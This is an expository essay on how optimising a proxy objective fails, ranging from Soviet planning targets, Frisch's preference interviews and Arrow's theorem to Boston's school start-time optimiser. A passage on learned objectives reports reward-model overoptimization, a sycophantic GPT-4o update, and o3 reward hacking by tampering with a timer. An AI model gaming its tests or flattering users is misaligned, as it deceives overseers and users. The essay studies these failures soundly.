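These stories involve three different failures. To separate them, suppose that planners schedule a tube mill to maximise its tonnage.

The first way the plan can fail is by specifying tonnage but not diameter. An honest manager who follows the schedule will produce too few thin tubes, and so will a computer, which has nothing to gain from cheating. Dantzig's brine was a failure of this kind, and so were the plans of foresters who managed woods for timber yield alone.

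A manager may also game the target. He knows his customers need thin tubes and could make them, but he makes thick ones because his bonus depends on tonnage. If the planners also require thin tubes, he may rush the welds instead. He can do this only because the measure leaves out some things of value. If it covered them all, he could not raise it without producing something worth having.

Misreporting is a separate problem, which a better objective cannot fix. Suppose the planners' objective includes diameter, strength and everything else the customers want, but the manager tells them that his mill can roll 8 tonnes an hour when it can roll 10. They will then calculate the best plan for a mill that rolls 8. To prevent this, they need an inspector, or a bonus scheme under which the manager earns more by reporting truthfully.

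### Goodhart, Campbell and the unmeasured task

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, made the best-known general statement about such measures in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975). British officials had relied on a stable relationship between interest rates and the amount of money people held, which broke down in the early 1970s. Goodhart remarked that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about British universities in 1997.

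The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. In one of his examples, private contractors in Texarkana, whose pay depended on pupils' test scores, taught the pupils the answers to particular test questions. The scores rose but no longer indicated what the pupils knew.

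Goodhart's and Campbell's laws are warnings, and neither gives the size of the damage or the conditions for it. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom supplied some conditions in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employee divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. Suppose there are two tasks, volume and quality, and the employer can measure only volume. If the employee does not mind risk, the best bonus for a little more effort on volume is

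*v* − *q* × *d*

where *v* is the value of that extra effort, *q* is the value of the same amount of effort on quality, and *d* is how much effort on quality the extra effort on volume displaces. If an hour on volume is worth 10 roubles, an hour on quality is worth 8, and each extra hour on volume displaces half an hour on quality, the best bonus is 10 − 4 = 6 roubles an hour. If it displaces a whole hour, the best bonus is only 2. The two tasks may also help each other, as when practice improves both speed and accuracy. Then *d* is negative, and the best bonus is more than 10.

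Employers sometimes do best to pay no bonus. For example, a manager might work ten hours a day for a fixed salary and not mind how he divides them between volume and quality. Suppose the value of his work is the hours he spends on volume times the hours he spends on quality, so that each is worthless without the other. On a salary, he splits his day equally because his employer asks him to, which gives 5 × 5 = 25. If a bonus for volume leads him to work twelve hours, all on volume, the value is 12 × 0 = 0. This result requires that he can freely move effort from quality to volume and that he will do useful work without a bonus, since otherwise a salary would also produce nothing.

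### What happens to an attribute the formula omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied a machine that does exactly what its formula specifies, unlike Holmström and Milgrom's employee, who has interests of his own. A person cares about several attributes of the world, all of which compete for limited resources, but the machine's objective includes only some of them.

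Suppose a factory has ten units of capacity to divide between tonnage and variety. Its customers value tonnage multiplied by variety, but its optimiser maximises only tonnage. At first the factory uses two units for tonnage and four for variety, and leaves four idle.

| Stage | Tonnage | Variety | Value to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Idle capacity used up | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Some variety given up | 8 | 2 | 16 |
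| All variety given up | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The best division is five units each, for a value of 25. Optimising tonnage nearly achieves this, because at first it only puts idle capacity to use. Anyone who judged the method by these early results would think it excellent. After that, each extra unit of tonnage requires giving up some variety.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles down, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. They also show that under some conditions the person's overall utility can fall arbitrarily low. Their proof assumes that more of each attribute is better, that each uses up some of the shared resources, and that the machine keeps optimising a fixed formula until no further gain is possible. If variety used no shared resources, or came as a by-product of tonnage, reducing it would not improve the optimiser's result.

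Planners can prevent the loss with a constraint. In the example, requiring at least four units of variety would keep the value at 24. But the constraint protects only variety, so durability would still fall to its minimum if nobody had thought to include it.

### Objectives learned from people's choices

Planners might have a computer learn the formula from people's choices instead of writing it themselves. Developers of language models do this with a reward model, which gives each answer a score. They show people pairs of answers and adjust the reward model until its scores predict which one people prefer. Under a common rule, if one answer scores one point higher than another, people should prefer it about 73 per cent of the time. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

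A reward model can capture qualities that nobody could define, such as a pleasant tone. But its errors matter more once something else optimises for its scores. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus a random error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Choosing the highest-scoring answer then improves quality, but on average by only half as much as the scores suggest, because the other half is luck. This resembles Kantorovich's example of picking out eggs by size. However, if very large errors are more common than very good answers, an optimiser can reach extremely high scores without any gain in quality, as Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024).

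Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let a large reward model stand in for human judges and trained smaller ones on its choices. Then they optimised a language model against the smaller ones and checked the results with the large one. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. When they generated many answers and picked the highest-scoring, the gain in the large model's score closely followed

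*d* × (*α* − *βd*)

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers are from the language model's usual ones, and *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and has disappeared by *d* = *α*/*β*. Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem but did not remove it. Since the "true" judge was also a model, these experiments show what happens when an optimiser uses an imperfect copy of a judge, but not whether the judge wants the right things. Nisan Stiennon and colleagues had already found a similar rise and fall with human judges in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020).

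In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too flattering. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Myra Cheng and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that people rated flattering answers as better, even though such answers made them less willing to repair a quarrel. A reward model that predicted these ratings perfectly would still reward flattery, even if users might well have preferred something else on reflection.

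For some tasks, such as programming, developers can use automatic tests instead of people's ratings, but models can game these too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's model o3 did so in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of research tasks. When it had to make a program faster, for example, it tampered with the timer. The rate was below 1 per cent on a larger set of tasks, probably because the model usually could not see how METR scored them.

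An objective learned from people's choices therefore leaves out less of what they want, because people respond to qualities they could not have listed. It still leaves some things out, since people cannot judge what they do not notice, and an optimiser can still exploit errors in the learned objective.

### More indicators, less pressure, more correction

Soviet ministries often responded to a bad indicator by adding others, for costs, assortment or the use of materials. This helps if each new indicator covers something important. But managers must still decide which to sacrifice when they conflict, so a set of indicators amounts to an objective function with unstated weights. If the Egorov story is true, the plant had one indicator for saving metal and another for delivering scrap, and it could not improve both. The managers had to guess which their superiors cared about more. Frisch suggested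 that, in a single plant, planners could supplement his output bonus with one for using the right input. Both bonuses require the planners to know the right answer in advance.

Another reply is to optimise less. In the factory with ten units of capacity, stopping once it had used up the idle units would have given a value of 24 out of a possible 25. But the planners could not have worked out when to stop from the tonnage figures. They would have had to ask the customers now and then, or inspect the tubes. Jessica Taylor suggested a method in *Quantilizers* (2016) that does not require finding the peak. A machine ranks the actions that people ordinarily take by the proxy and picks at random from the top tenth, say, instead of taking the very best. The expected harm is then at most ten times that of ordinary behaviour. This is reassuring if ordinary behaviour is very safe, but the machine gives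 up any gain that would require an action people never take.

In *Correlated Proxies* (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan prove that if a proxy correlates with the true objective under ordinary behaviour, an optimiser pursuing the proxy can improve the true objective, as long as a large enough penalty keeps it close to the situations that ordinary behaviour leads to. Anyone relying on this result still needs at least some evidence about the true objective to have good reason to believe the correlation exists.

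The remaining reply is to keep the objective open to correction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person in their model can do better by updating the machine's objective as the world changes. Customers running short of variety could add it to the objective before it disappeared. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) that a machine unsure of its objective may also have a reason to accept correction. Suppose a plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to a person and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20. If the machine carries it out, the expected value is −2. If she knows which it is and can stop the machine when the plan is bad, the expected value is 6. The advantage shrinks if she often makes mistakes, and disappears if the machine is already certain.

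Correction works less well with people who can anticipate it. Soviet planners revised their targets constantly. Cliff reports that in the 1950s they raised the list of products for one plant in Grozny 18 times and changed its monthly and quarterly plans 10 times. Managers who expected such changes kept hidden reserves to meet them. Correction also produced the ratchet effect, because planners raised a target once they learned that it had been too low. The machine in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model does not anticipate the next update, but a factory manager does, and he can influence it by choosing what the planners learn.

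## Asking politicians and planners for their preference function

Soviet ministries resorted to output targets partly because nobody could give them a formula for the government's goals. Ragnar Frisch, who shared the first Nobel memorial prize in economics with Jan Tinbergen in 1969, thought that an economist could obtain such a formula by interviewing the people in charge. He wanted the preference function of whoever actually governed, whether "a junta of powerful men or a democratic parliament", and said that it had little to do with the welfare functions of abstract economic theory. Tinbergen (1974) recalled in his obituary of Frisch, *A sketch*, that Frisch had tried to explain to Nehru in India and Nasser in Egypt how to put their political preferences into a form that a planner could maximise.

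### Choices between two packages

Frisch's Lindau lecture, *Cooperation Between Politicians and Econometricians on the Formalization of Political Preferences* (1971), describes how an economist can work out politicians' preference function in three stages. He first drafts a rough function from what he knows of the country's politics, then improves it through interviews. Finally, he puts the function into a computer model of the economy, calculates the best plan and shows it to the politicians. If they dislike the plan, he changes the function and calculates again.

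The preference function should cover matters on which people can form an opinion without being economists, such as unemployment. For each matter, Frisch set a good value and a bad value, far enough apart for people to care about the difference but close enough for them to imagine it. He then asked the politician to choose between two packages, each combining the good value of one matter with the bad value of another.

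Suppose a minister must choose between 5% growth with 6% unemployment and 2% growth with 2% unemployment. She chooses the first package. The economist now keeps everything else fixed and varies the growth in that package:

| Question | Growth in the first package (unemployment 6%) | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | first package |
| 2 | 2% | second package |
| 3 | 3.5% | first package |
| 4 | 2.75% | second package |
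| 5 | 3.125% | second package |
| 6 | 3.3125% | first package |
| 7 | 3.22% | cannot choose |

The interviewer doesn't need to ask question 2, because at 2% growth the first package is no better on growth and worse on unemployment. After that, each new figure is halfway between the last one and the most recent one that received the opposite answer. Frisch found that this method converged quickly. People also took longer to answer as they approached the point where they valued the two packages equally, so an interviewer could guess where it lay by timing their answers.

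The tie is at about 3.2%. The minister would therefore accept 4 more points of unemployment in return for 1.2 more points of growth, so a point of unemployment counts as much as 0.3 points of growth. Her preference function, as far as this pair goes, is

growth − 0.3 × unemployment

and both of the tied packages score 1.4.

Five variables form ten pairs, but the economist needs to ask a series of questions about only four of them, provided those four link all the variables. If he knows how the minister trades growth for unemployment and growth for inflation, he can work out how she trades unemployment for inflation. He can use the remaining pairs to check her answers. A single tie, where she rates two options equally, gives only a constant weight. Frisch also allowed weights to change with a variable's level, since a rise in unemployment from 2% to 3% may matter less than one from 9% to 10%.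 Estimating such weights requires more ties.

### Why the minister should believe in Santa Claus

Frisch told his subjects to imagine that Santa Claus was offering them the packages. They were to say which they would take, ignoring the policies that might bring it about.

The computer model already contains the economy's constraints. Suppose the minister believes that low unemployment causes inflation, and so marks down every package with low unemployment. The economist would then give unemployment too small a weight. When he put the function into a model in which low unemployment also raises prices, he would count the same inflation twice. If the minister's beliefs about the economy were wrong, her mistakes would also enter the objective function, where better data could not correct them.

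The model applies the constraints in the third stage. Suppose it finds that only these plans are feasible:

| Plan | Growth | Unemployment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0% | 6% | 3.2 |
| B | 4.4% | 3% | 3.5 |
| C | 3.5% | 2% | 2.9 |

The formula selects plan B. If the minister says 3% unemployment is still too high and she wants plan C, the economist has to raise the weight on unemployment from 0.3 to more than 0.9, which contradicts her answers in the interview. Frisch would have trusted her reaction to the plan. He expected the exchange to continue until the politicians were satisfied or the economist politely explained that they could not have everything at once.

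A minister who can choose from a list of three plans does not need a preference function. The function becomes useful when a computer has to choose among thousands of plans that she will never see. If its weights are revised after she reacts to one plan, her reaction is weak evidence that the new weights are right for the others.

### What the interviews produced

In October 1970 Frisch tried the method on a senior civil servant in the Norwegian finance ministry. The official listed 17 matters of concern for the following year, and they used the first five:

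| | Good value | Bad value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of unemployed | 10,000 | 23,000 |
| Growth of national product | 6% | 2% |
| Index of regional income inequality | 0% | 40% |
| Rise in consumer prices | 2% | 7% |
| Balance of trade in goods (kroner) | −3 billion | −11 billion |

The answers were fairly consistent. Frisch got a ratio of 0.675 when he compared unemployment with regional inequality directly, and about 0.72, which is 7 per cent higher, when he calculated it by comparing each with growth.

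Another result looked absurd because the official seemed willing to give up a whole percentage point of growth to improve the trade balance by only 123 million kroner. Frisch explained that the official had judged two options equal at a point where the deficit was very large, and that the size of the deficit had frightened the official. If the questions followed the usual pattern, the two options were probably 6% growth with a deficit of 11 billion and 2% growth with a deficit of about 10.5 billion. Judging these equal may be sensible in a country close to a currency crisis. But Frisch had assumed constant weights, which implied that reducing the deficit from 11 billion to 3 billion would be worth 65 points of growth, so optimising this function would mean sacrificing nearly everything else to the trade balance.

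The trade balance also fits badly with Santa Claus, because few people care about it for its own sake. The official presumably feared what a large deficit would lead to. Frisch knew this and would have preferred to leave the trade balance out and use the model to calculate its effects on the things people do care about, but he included it to keep the analysis simple.

The Netherlands was a natural place to try such methods because Tinbergen had been the first director of its Central Planning Bureau. *A Night Train in Broad Daylight* (2019) describes the Bureau as the government's most prominent scientific adviser on the economy. In 1959 two Dutch planners, C. J. van Eijk and J. Sandee, published an early attempt to calculate an optimal policy for the country from a formula for its policymakers' preferences. According to *How econometric models help policy makers*, a paper from the Bureau,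 Tinbergen thought the welfare function would be too difficult to specify, whereas Frisch worried more about whether the economic model was reliable.

Dutch economists later questioned the politicians themselves. *The Measurement of Quadratic Preference Functions with Small Samples* (Merkies and Nijman, 1981) describes how seven parties in the lower house of parliament rated 16 policy programmes, each with its own values for five variables. This shows that parties will answer such questions. But a quadratic function of five variables has 21 coefficients if every weight can change with the level of every variable. Sixteen ratings cannot determine them without further assumptions. Even if the weight on each variable depends only on that variable's own level, there are 11 coefficients, which leaves five ratings to test the fit. More ratings would help, but a party asked to rate a hundred programmes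 would probably start answering carelessly.

Since 1986 the Bureau has instead calculated the effects of the parties' election programmes at their request. The parties choose their own measures, and voters can compare the estimated effects on employment or public debt. Frisch hoped that his method would force each party to admit the consequences of its position in public, and the Bureau's calculations achieve this without requiring anyone to state a preference function.

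### Whose function, and who knows the numbers?

At the 1963 study week on development planning, the French economist Maurice Allais objected to letting the political authority decide what society prefers. He also asked who could put numbers to the variables, since politicians do not know econometrics. Both objections are known from Frisch's reply.

In Frisch's Santa Claus answer to the second objection, the politician need only say which package she prefers, and the economist supplies the econometrics. This is a good answer as long as she can judge the variables without a model, as she can with unemployment. On the first objection, Frisch said that nobody had yet invented any machinery other than politics for steering an economy, so he took the existence of some authority as given. That is a reasonable starting point for an adviser, but it means accepting that the function may not reflect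 what the people want. If the authority is a junta, for example, even a perfect interview will yield only the junta's preferences.

Frisch's Norwegian colleague Leif Johansen reviewed Frisch's work on the problem in *Establishing preference functions for macroeconomic decision models* (1974). Merkies and Nijman take from Johansen the name "direct interviewing" for asking policymakers about their preferences. The main alternative is to infer the weights from what a government has done. If it kept unemployment at 4% when it could have had 3% by giving up half a point of growth, a one-point cut in unemployment was apparently worth less to it than half a point of growth. Frisch acknowledged that people may answer one way and act another, and inferring the weights from actions avoids this problem. But it assumes that the government knew its options and chose the best of them. An economist who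 infers the weights this way and then calculates the optimal policy will tend to recommend what the government was already doing.

### Two-level planning in Hungary

János Kornai had to give real planners an objective function. He and his colleagues began with single industries. For the Hungarian cotton industry, they took the required output from the official plan and minimised its cost, assuming that other industries could use the resources saved. This objective is less suitable for a whole country, because no other industries are left to use the savings. Kornai pointed out in *Mathematical Planning of Structural Decisions* (1967) that the saved resources might just become idle factories and unemployed workers.

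A national model was also too large for the computers of the time. Kornai and the mathematician Tamás Lipták published a way to divide it in *Two-Level Planning* (1965). In Dantzig and Wolfe's procedure, the centre announces prices and the enterprises reply with plans. Kornai and Lipták reversed this, so that the centre announces quantities and the sectors reply with shadow prices.

Suppose the centre has 100 workers to divide between textiles and shoes, and wants to earn as much foreign currency as possible. It starts with 50 in each. Each sector works out its own best plan and reports how much one more worker would add. Textiles reports $30 a day and shoes $20, so the centre moves workers to textiles. If each move lowers the textile figure by a dollar and raises the shoe figure by a dollar, the two figures meet at $25 after five moves, and further moves would not raise earnings. The centre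 never needs to know how either sector makes its goods. In the full model, the centre also sets how much each sector must supply and divides materials among the sectors.

The procedure resembled existing Hungarian practice, in which the planning board sent down provisional figures and the ministries sent back proposals. Kornai recognised that the procedure gave sectors a reason to lie, since a sector that exaggerated its shadow price would receive more workers. He suggested making sectors pay for resources at the rates they reported. Lipták's mathematics did not require this because it assumed the reports were correct.

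The objective in their model was the country's foreign currency balance. Kornai wrote that he had chosen it at first only as an illustration. When he later looked for the right objective, he concluded that the country's leaders did not have one.

### Why Kornai stopped looking for the leaders' function

Kornai found that he could not separate what was necessary, which in principle belonged in the constraints, from what was merely desirable, which belonged in the objective. Some increase in living standards was necessary, because a modern economy cannot function if they stagnate, but nobody could say whether the necessary increase was 1 per cent a year or 3 per cent. Some aims, such as a higher level of culture, had no natural unit. Nor did anyone have relative weights for the aims, a difficulty close to the one Neurath had seen in comparing incommensurable goods.

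Kornai knew that consultants had obtained such weights from company directors, and he had interviewed executives about choices between safe and risky outcomes. But he thought it naive to expect a country's leaders to supply weights by answering questions such as how many primary schools were worth a million dollars of foreign reserves.

His main argument concerns what it means to have a preference at all. We can say that a shopper prefers beef to pork because she has faced the choice many times and usually bought beef, even when pork was cheaper. Kornai listed four conditions that make this reasonable:

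- the same person decides each time;
- circumstances change little;
- the choice recurs often;
- there are many options.

Hungarian planning met none of these conditions. The leadership, its policies and the international situation had all changed repeatedly. The leaders voted on long-term plans only every three to five years, and the planning board had never offered them several complete plans to choose from. In 1950 they discarded a plan they had already accepted and adopted another. Kornai thought it meaningless to say that this revealed a preference for the new plan, because they never faced the same choice again.

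Kornai also thought that leaders discovered what they wanted during planning, as they learned what was possible. Frisch allowed for revision too, but he treated it as a way to get closer to a preference function that the politicians already had. If Kornai was right, the conversation helps create their preferences, and an economist cannot assume that the weights from one plan will hold for the next.

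The choices Frisch's packages present are imaginary, and the official bears no responsibility for them. Frisch could have argued that they provide the repeated choices that history doesn't, since an official can make fifty of them in an afternoon, in unchanged circumstances. The finance ministry's interview shows that people can answer consistently under these conditions, but not that they would decide the same way when a real plan was at stake.

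Kornai still proposed to optimise, but with each of the leaders' targets as a constraint, set at its level in the official plan, and one useful quantity to maximise. If the official plan set certain levels of consumption and investment, the computer would look for a plan that provided at least as much of both and earned more foreign currency. The leaders could then accept it without weighing consumption against investment. Foreign currency was a convenient choice because they could decide later whether to use it to repay debts or import consumer goods. The other objectives he discussed were maximising consumption in fixed proportions, as Kantorovich had proposed, and minimising labour.

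This works well when the official plan is wasteful. If it is already efficient, the computer can find no such improvement, and someone must give up part of one target to gain more of another. For these cases, Kornai proposed to calculate a range of efficient plans. With two aims, such as consumption and investment, the computer maximises

*λ* × consumption + (1 − *λ*) × investment

for various values of *λ* between 0 and 1, and the leaders choose among the results. In steps of a tenth, this takes 11 calculations. Five aims would take 1,001, and few politicians would read that many plans.

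By 1978, economists from East and West were discussing similar uses of the objective function at a meeting near Vienna. In his introduction to the proceedings, Mitra (1978), *Long-Term Economic Planning*, suggested that planners could try objectives that tolerate different degrees of inequality and look at the resulting plans before deciding how much inequality to accept. People can then use the formula to form a preference, rather than needing one in advance. Kornai moved further away from central planning. Two-level planning proved too slow in practice, and he came to accept Hayek's criticisms over Lange's proposals.

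### When neither package is better

Frisch assumed that his subjects' preferences were complete, meaning that they could compare any two packages, and he called this determinateness. The interview depends on this assumption, because when the minister can no longer choose between two packages, the economist treats them as tied.

Philosophers have a test for whether someone who cannot choose between two options is indifferent between them. Suppose a minister cannot choose between 3.2% growth with 6% unemployment and 2% growth with 2% unemployment. An economist then raises the growth in the first package to 3.3%. The minister certainly prefers this to the original first package. If she was indifferent between the two original packages, she should now prefer the improved one to the second package as well. But she may find the choice just as hard as before. In that case she was not indifferent,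 and no preference function can represent her attitude, because it would have to give the two original packages the same score and the improved one a higher score than both.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz used this small-improvement argument in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) to conclude that some options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Ruth Chang accepts that such options are not equal but denies that they are incomparable, because she holds that they can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Others reply that the minister may not know which package she prefers, or that "better" is too vague to settle close cases. She may also be unable to notice a tenth of a point of growth, but if even half a point doesn't settle the matter, this last explanation is unlikely.

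The economist can look for a gap by approaching the tie from both sides. Suppose the minister stops being able to choose at 3.6% when he lowers growth from 5%, and at 2.9% when he raises it from 2%. Her answers are compatible with any weight on unemployment between about 0.23 and 0.4, but Frisch's halving procedure would give some point in that range as her exact weight. The slow answers Frisch noticed don't distinguish a tie from a gap, because people are also slow when they find two things hard to compare.

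A gap does not always affect which plan is best. In the earlier example, plan B is best at every weight between 0.2 and 0.9, so the minister's uncertainty makes no difference. But if plan A offered 5.3% growth instead of 5%, it would be best at weights below 0.3, and plan B would be best just above that. Using a single weight would then mean choosing a plan on a question the minister had not settled. To be honest with her, analysts would have to present both plans and explain that her answers are not enough to choose between them.

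### Three parties and one function

Once each party had its own preference function, Frisch wanted the parties to negotiate a common one. He thought that parliament should spend most of its time on this instead of debating measures one by one, which he called a "prehistoric method".

Suppose three parties with equal numbers of seats have rated three plans, with 10 for the best and 0 for the worst:

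| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Centre | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Conservatives | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 16 | 19 | 14 |

If parliament votes on two plans at a time, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, as happened with the three neighbours and their park, pool and library. If it votes on two plans and then puts the winner against the third, the plan left until last always wins, so whoever sets the order decides the outcome.

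Plan B clearly wins when the ratings are added up, but adding them assumes that 10 points for Labour are worth as much as 10 points for the Conservatives. Frisch's interviews cannot establish this, because they determine only the ratios between a party's weights. If the Conservatives' ratings counted double, the totals would be 22, 19 and 24, and plan C would win.

Fixing the scale at 0 to 10 for everyone does not solve the problem. Suppose someone proposes a plan D, which the Centre considers terrible and the others rate at 1. The Centre gives D 0, which raises its scores for A to 5 and C to 7 and leaves B at 10. The totals become 21 for A, 19 for B, 17 for C and 2 for D. Adding a plan that nobody wants has put A ahead of B, although no party has changed its mind about either.

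Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this kind of difficulty is general. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, at least two, who may rank the options in any order. No rule that turns their rankings into a complete and transitive collective ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking;
- the collective ranking of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two;
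- no single voter's preferences always prevail.

Majority voting fails because its ranking can be circular, as it is here. The ratings from 0 to 10 violate the second condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow's theorem uses only rankings, but Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that knowing how strongly each voter feels does not help unless one voter's strength of feeling can be compared with another's.

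Economists disagree about how much this matters. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, joins many others in rejecting the independence condition for ethical judgements, and thinks most of the profession has misread the theorem as a disturbing paradox. The condition is demanding, because how people rank other options can be evidence of how much they care about the two being compared. But someone who drops it still has to choose a scale, and in the example that choice determines which plan is selected.

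Frisch's negotiated compromise avoids Arrow's theorem in a formal sense. Arrow asked for a rule that works for every possible set of rankings, and negotiation is not such a rule. If the parties agree on weights, the resulting function gives a complete and transitive ranking, as any numerical formula does. But the same three parties could agree on different weights depending on who drafts the first proposal or who would suffer most if the talks failed. The function is therefore better described as an agreement among the parties than as society's preference function, and they may want to renegotiate it after every election.

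They would also have reason to misstate their preferences. Suppose one party gives unemployment a weight of 0.2, another gives it 0.6, and the economist proposes the average, 0.4. The second party can get its preferred 0.6 by claiming a weight of 1.0. The first can then restore the average to 0.4 only by claiming −0.2, a negative weight that would treat unemployment as desirable.

With three parties, the economist could take the middle of the stated weights instead. If they are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the result is 0.3, and neither outer party can move it closer to its own figure by exaggerating. Votes on a single weight would not cycle either, as long as each party prefers a weight closer to its own. But Frisch's five variables require four such weights. Parties may then trade a concession on inflation for one on unemployment, and there is no guarantee that they will answer honestly or that votes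 will not cycle.

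## Boston's attempt to optimise school start times

In 2017 Boston Public Schools used an optimiser to choose the hours of all 125 of its schools. Officials picked from computed timetables, much as Kornai had suggested for national plans, rather than answering questions about imaginary packages as Frisch's civil servant had. The district announced the chosen timetable in December and withdrew it about two weeks later, after thousands of people signed a petition against it. It kept the bus routes that the researchers behind the optimiser had computed that summer.

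School hours and bus routes are connected because one bus can serve several schools in a morning if they start at different times. Under a policy from 1990, Boston's schools started at about 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30. They were supposed to swap times every five years, but nobody enforced this. By 2017, 74 per cent of high-school students started before 8:00, although American paediatricians recommend 8:30 or later for teenagers. A third of elementary pupils finished after 4:00. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, also found that elementary schools started later in richer neighbourhoods, with a correlation of 0.78 between household income and start time. The three researchers, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had won the district's open competition for a better way to plan its buses.

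### Fewer buses on the old timetable

District staff had planned the routes by hand. The MIT team's method has four steps:

1. Assign pupils to stops within walking distance, using few stops.
2. Link each school's stops into trips on which no pupil rides too long. Do this several times, so that some versions use fewer buses and others have shorter rides.
3. Choose one version for each school so that buses can go on from one school to the next.
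4. Join the trips into a day's schedule for each bus.

The third step matters most. Suppose school A starts at 7:30 and needs five buses. School B starts at 8:30 and can use either four trips of 65 minutes or five trips of 40 minutes. Four trips look better for B alone, but they have to begin at 7:25, before A's buses are free, so the district needs nine buses. The shorter trips begin at 7:50, so A's five buses can do them. In tests on artificial districts, choosing between two sets of trips for each school improved the result by 20 per cent.

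The method needed 530 buses on the existing timetable, compared with 650 in the manual plan. The district cautiously removed 50 buses in the first year, which saved almost $5 million. The average ride stayed at about 23 minutes.

### A formula for start times

With ten possible start times for each of 125 schools, there are 10¹²⁵ timetables, so nobody could compute bus routes for them all. The team instead scored pairs of trips as a proxy for cost. A pair scores −1 if one bus could begin the second trip as soon as it finished the first, and the score rises to 0 as the wait grows. If the longest useful wait is 30 minutes, a gap of 6 minutes scores −0.8. A lower total should mean a cheaper timetable. Because the scores covered only two schools at a time, the computer chose too few early and late starts, which wasted buses. The team corrected this by adding a reward for spreading the times out.

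The team then added penalties for other things the district wanted to avoid. In simplified form, the computer minimised

*a* × bus cost + *b* × high-school students starting before 8:00 + *c* × elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 + *d* × bad times for schools with many special-needs pupils

The algorithm repeatedly picked a few schools at random and found their best times while the others stayed fixed. This method doesn't guarantee the best timetable, but it came close in tests. The team also added constraints, such as one that kept large neighbouring high schools from letting out at the same time.

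The aims came from a consultation the district had begun in 2016, and the district set the weights *a* to *d*. The team explored tens of thousands of trade-offs for the district. A timetable chosen only to save buses would have needed just 450. The team also found that Boston could reduce early high-school starts and late elementary finishes together at little or no extra cost. Officials could therefore see the consequences of a set of weights before choosing it, but only those the model measured.

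### What the survey asked

The district had also surveyed families and staff. Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), a set of slides for the city's School Committee, reports answers from 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff. They rated every start time from 7:00 to 9:30, in 15-minute steps, on a scale from 1 ("strongly dislike") to 7 ("strongly like"). The researchers rescaled the answers so that each person's favourite time scored 1 and their least favourite 0. They averaged the scores for each school, counting parents twice as heavily as staff, a ratio the district had chosen.

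Rescaling removes differences in how generously people rate things, but also in how much a bad time would hurt them. Suppose one mother gives a 9:30 start a 7 and a 7:15 start a 6, because she can manage either. Another gives the 9:30 start a 7 and the 7:15 start a 1, because she would lose her job if school finished early. If these are their highest and lowest ratings, both mothers end up with a score of 1 for 9:30 and 0 for 7:15.

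The most popular times were between 8:00 and 8:30, but parents disagreed even within schools. At one large elementary school, every time had at least one parent who liked it and at least one who disliked it. Raising the average rating by one point could require dozens more buses and cost tens of millions of dollars. The district stopped trying to maximise the average and pursued its broader aims instead. Officials doubted that the average meant much, although Arrow's theorem was not the obstacle, since averaging ratings always produces a ranking.

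### The December timetable

On 6 December 2017 the School Committee, whose members the mayor appoints, unanimously approved the new policy, and the district announced the times that week. Schools would start at ten different times between 7:15 and 9:30, and 84 per cent would have new hours. *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) reports a count by the office of Michelle Wu, then president of the City Council, in which 17 elementary schools moved by two hours or more. Some went from 9:30 to 7:15. Estimates of the savings ran up to $15 million or $18 million a year, which the district promised to spend in classrooms.

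| | Old timetable | Proposed timetable |
|---|---|---|
| High-school students starting before 8:00 | 74% | 6% |
| Elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 | 33% | 15% |
| White elementary pupils starting before 8:00 | 10% | just under half |
| Latino elementary pupils starting before 8:00 | 27% | just under half |
| Black elementary pupils starting before 8:00 | 31% | just under half |

The figures by race come from the district, as reported in GBH's *Parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017). More than 80 people signed up to complain at the School Committee's next meeting, and an online petition gathered nearly 9,000 signatures. Wu and four other councillors asked the district to reconsider. On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the timetable. He told families that it had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we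 intended", according to GBH's *Boston Public Schools reverses decision to change start times* (2017).

### The cost of disruption

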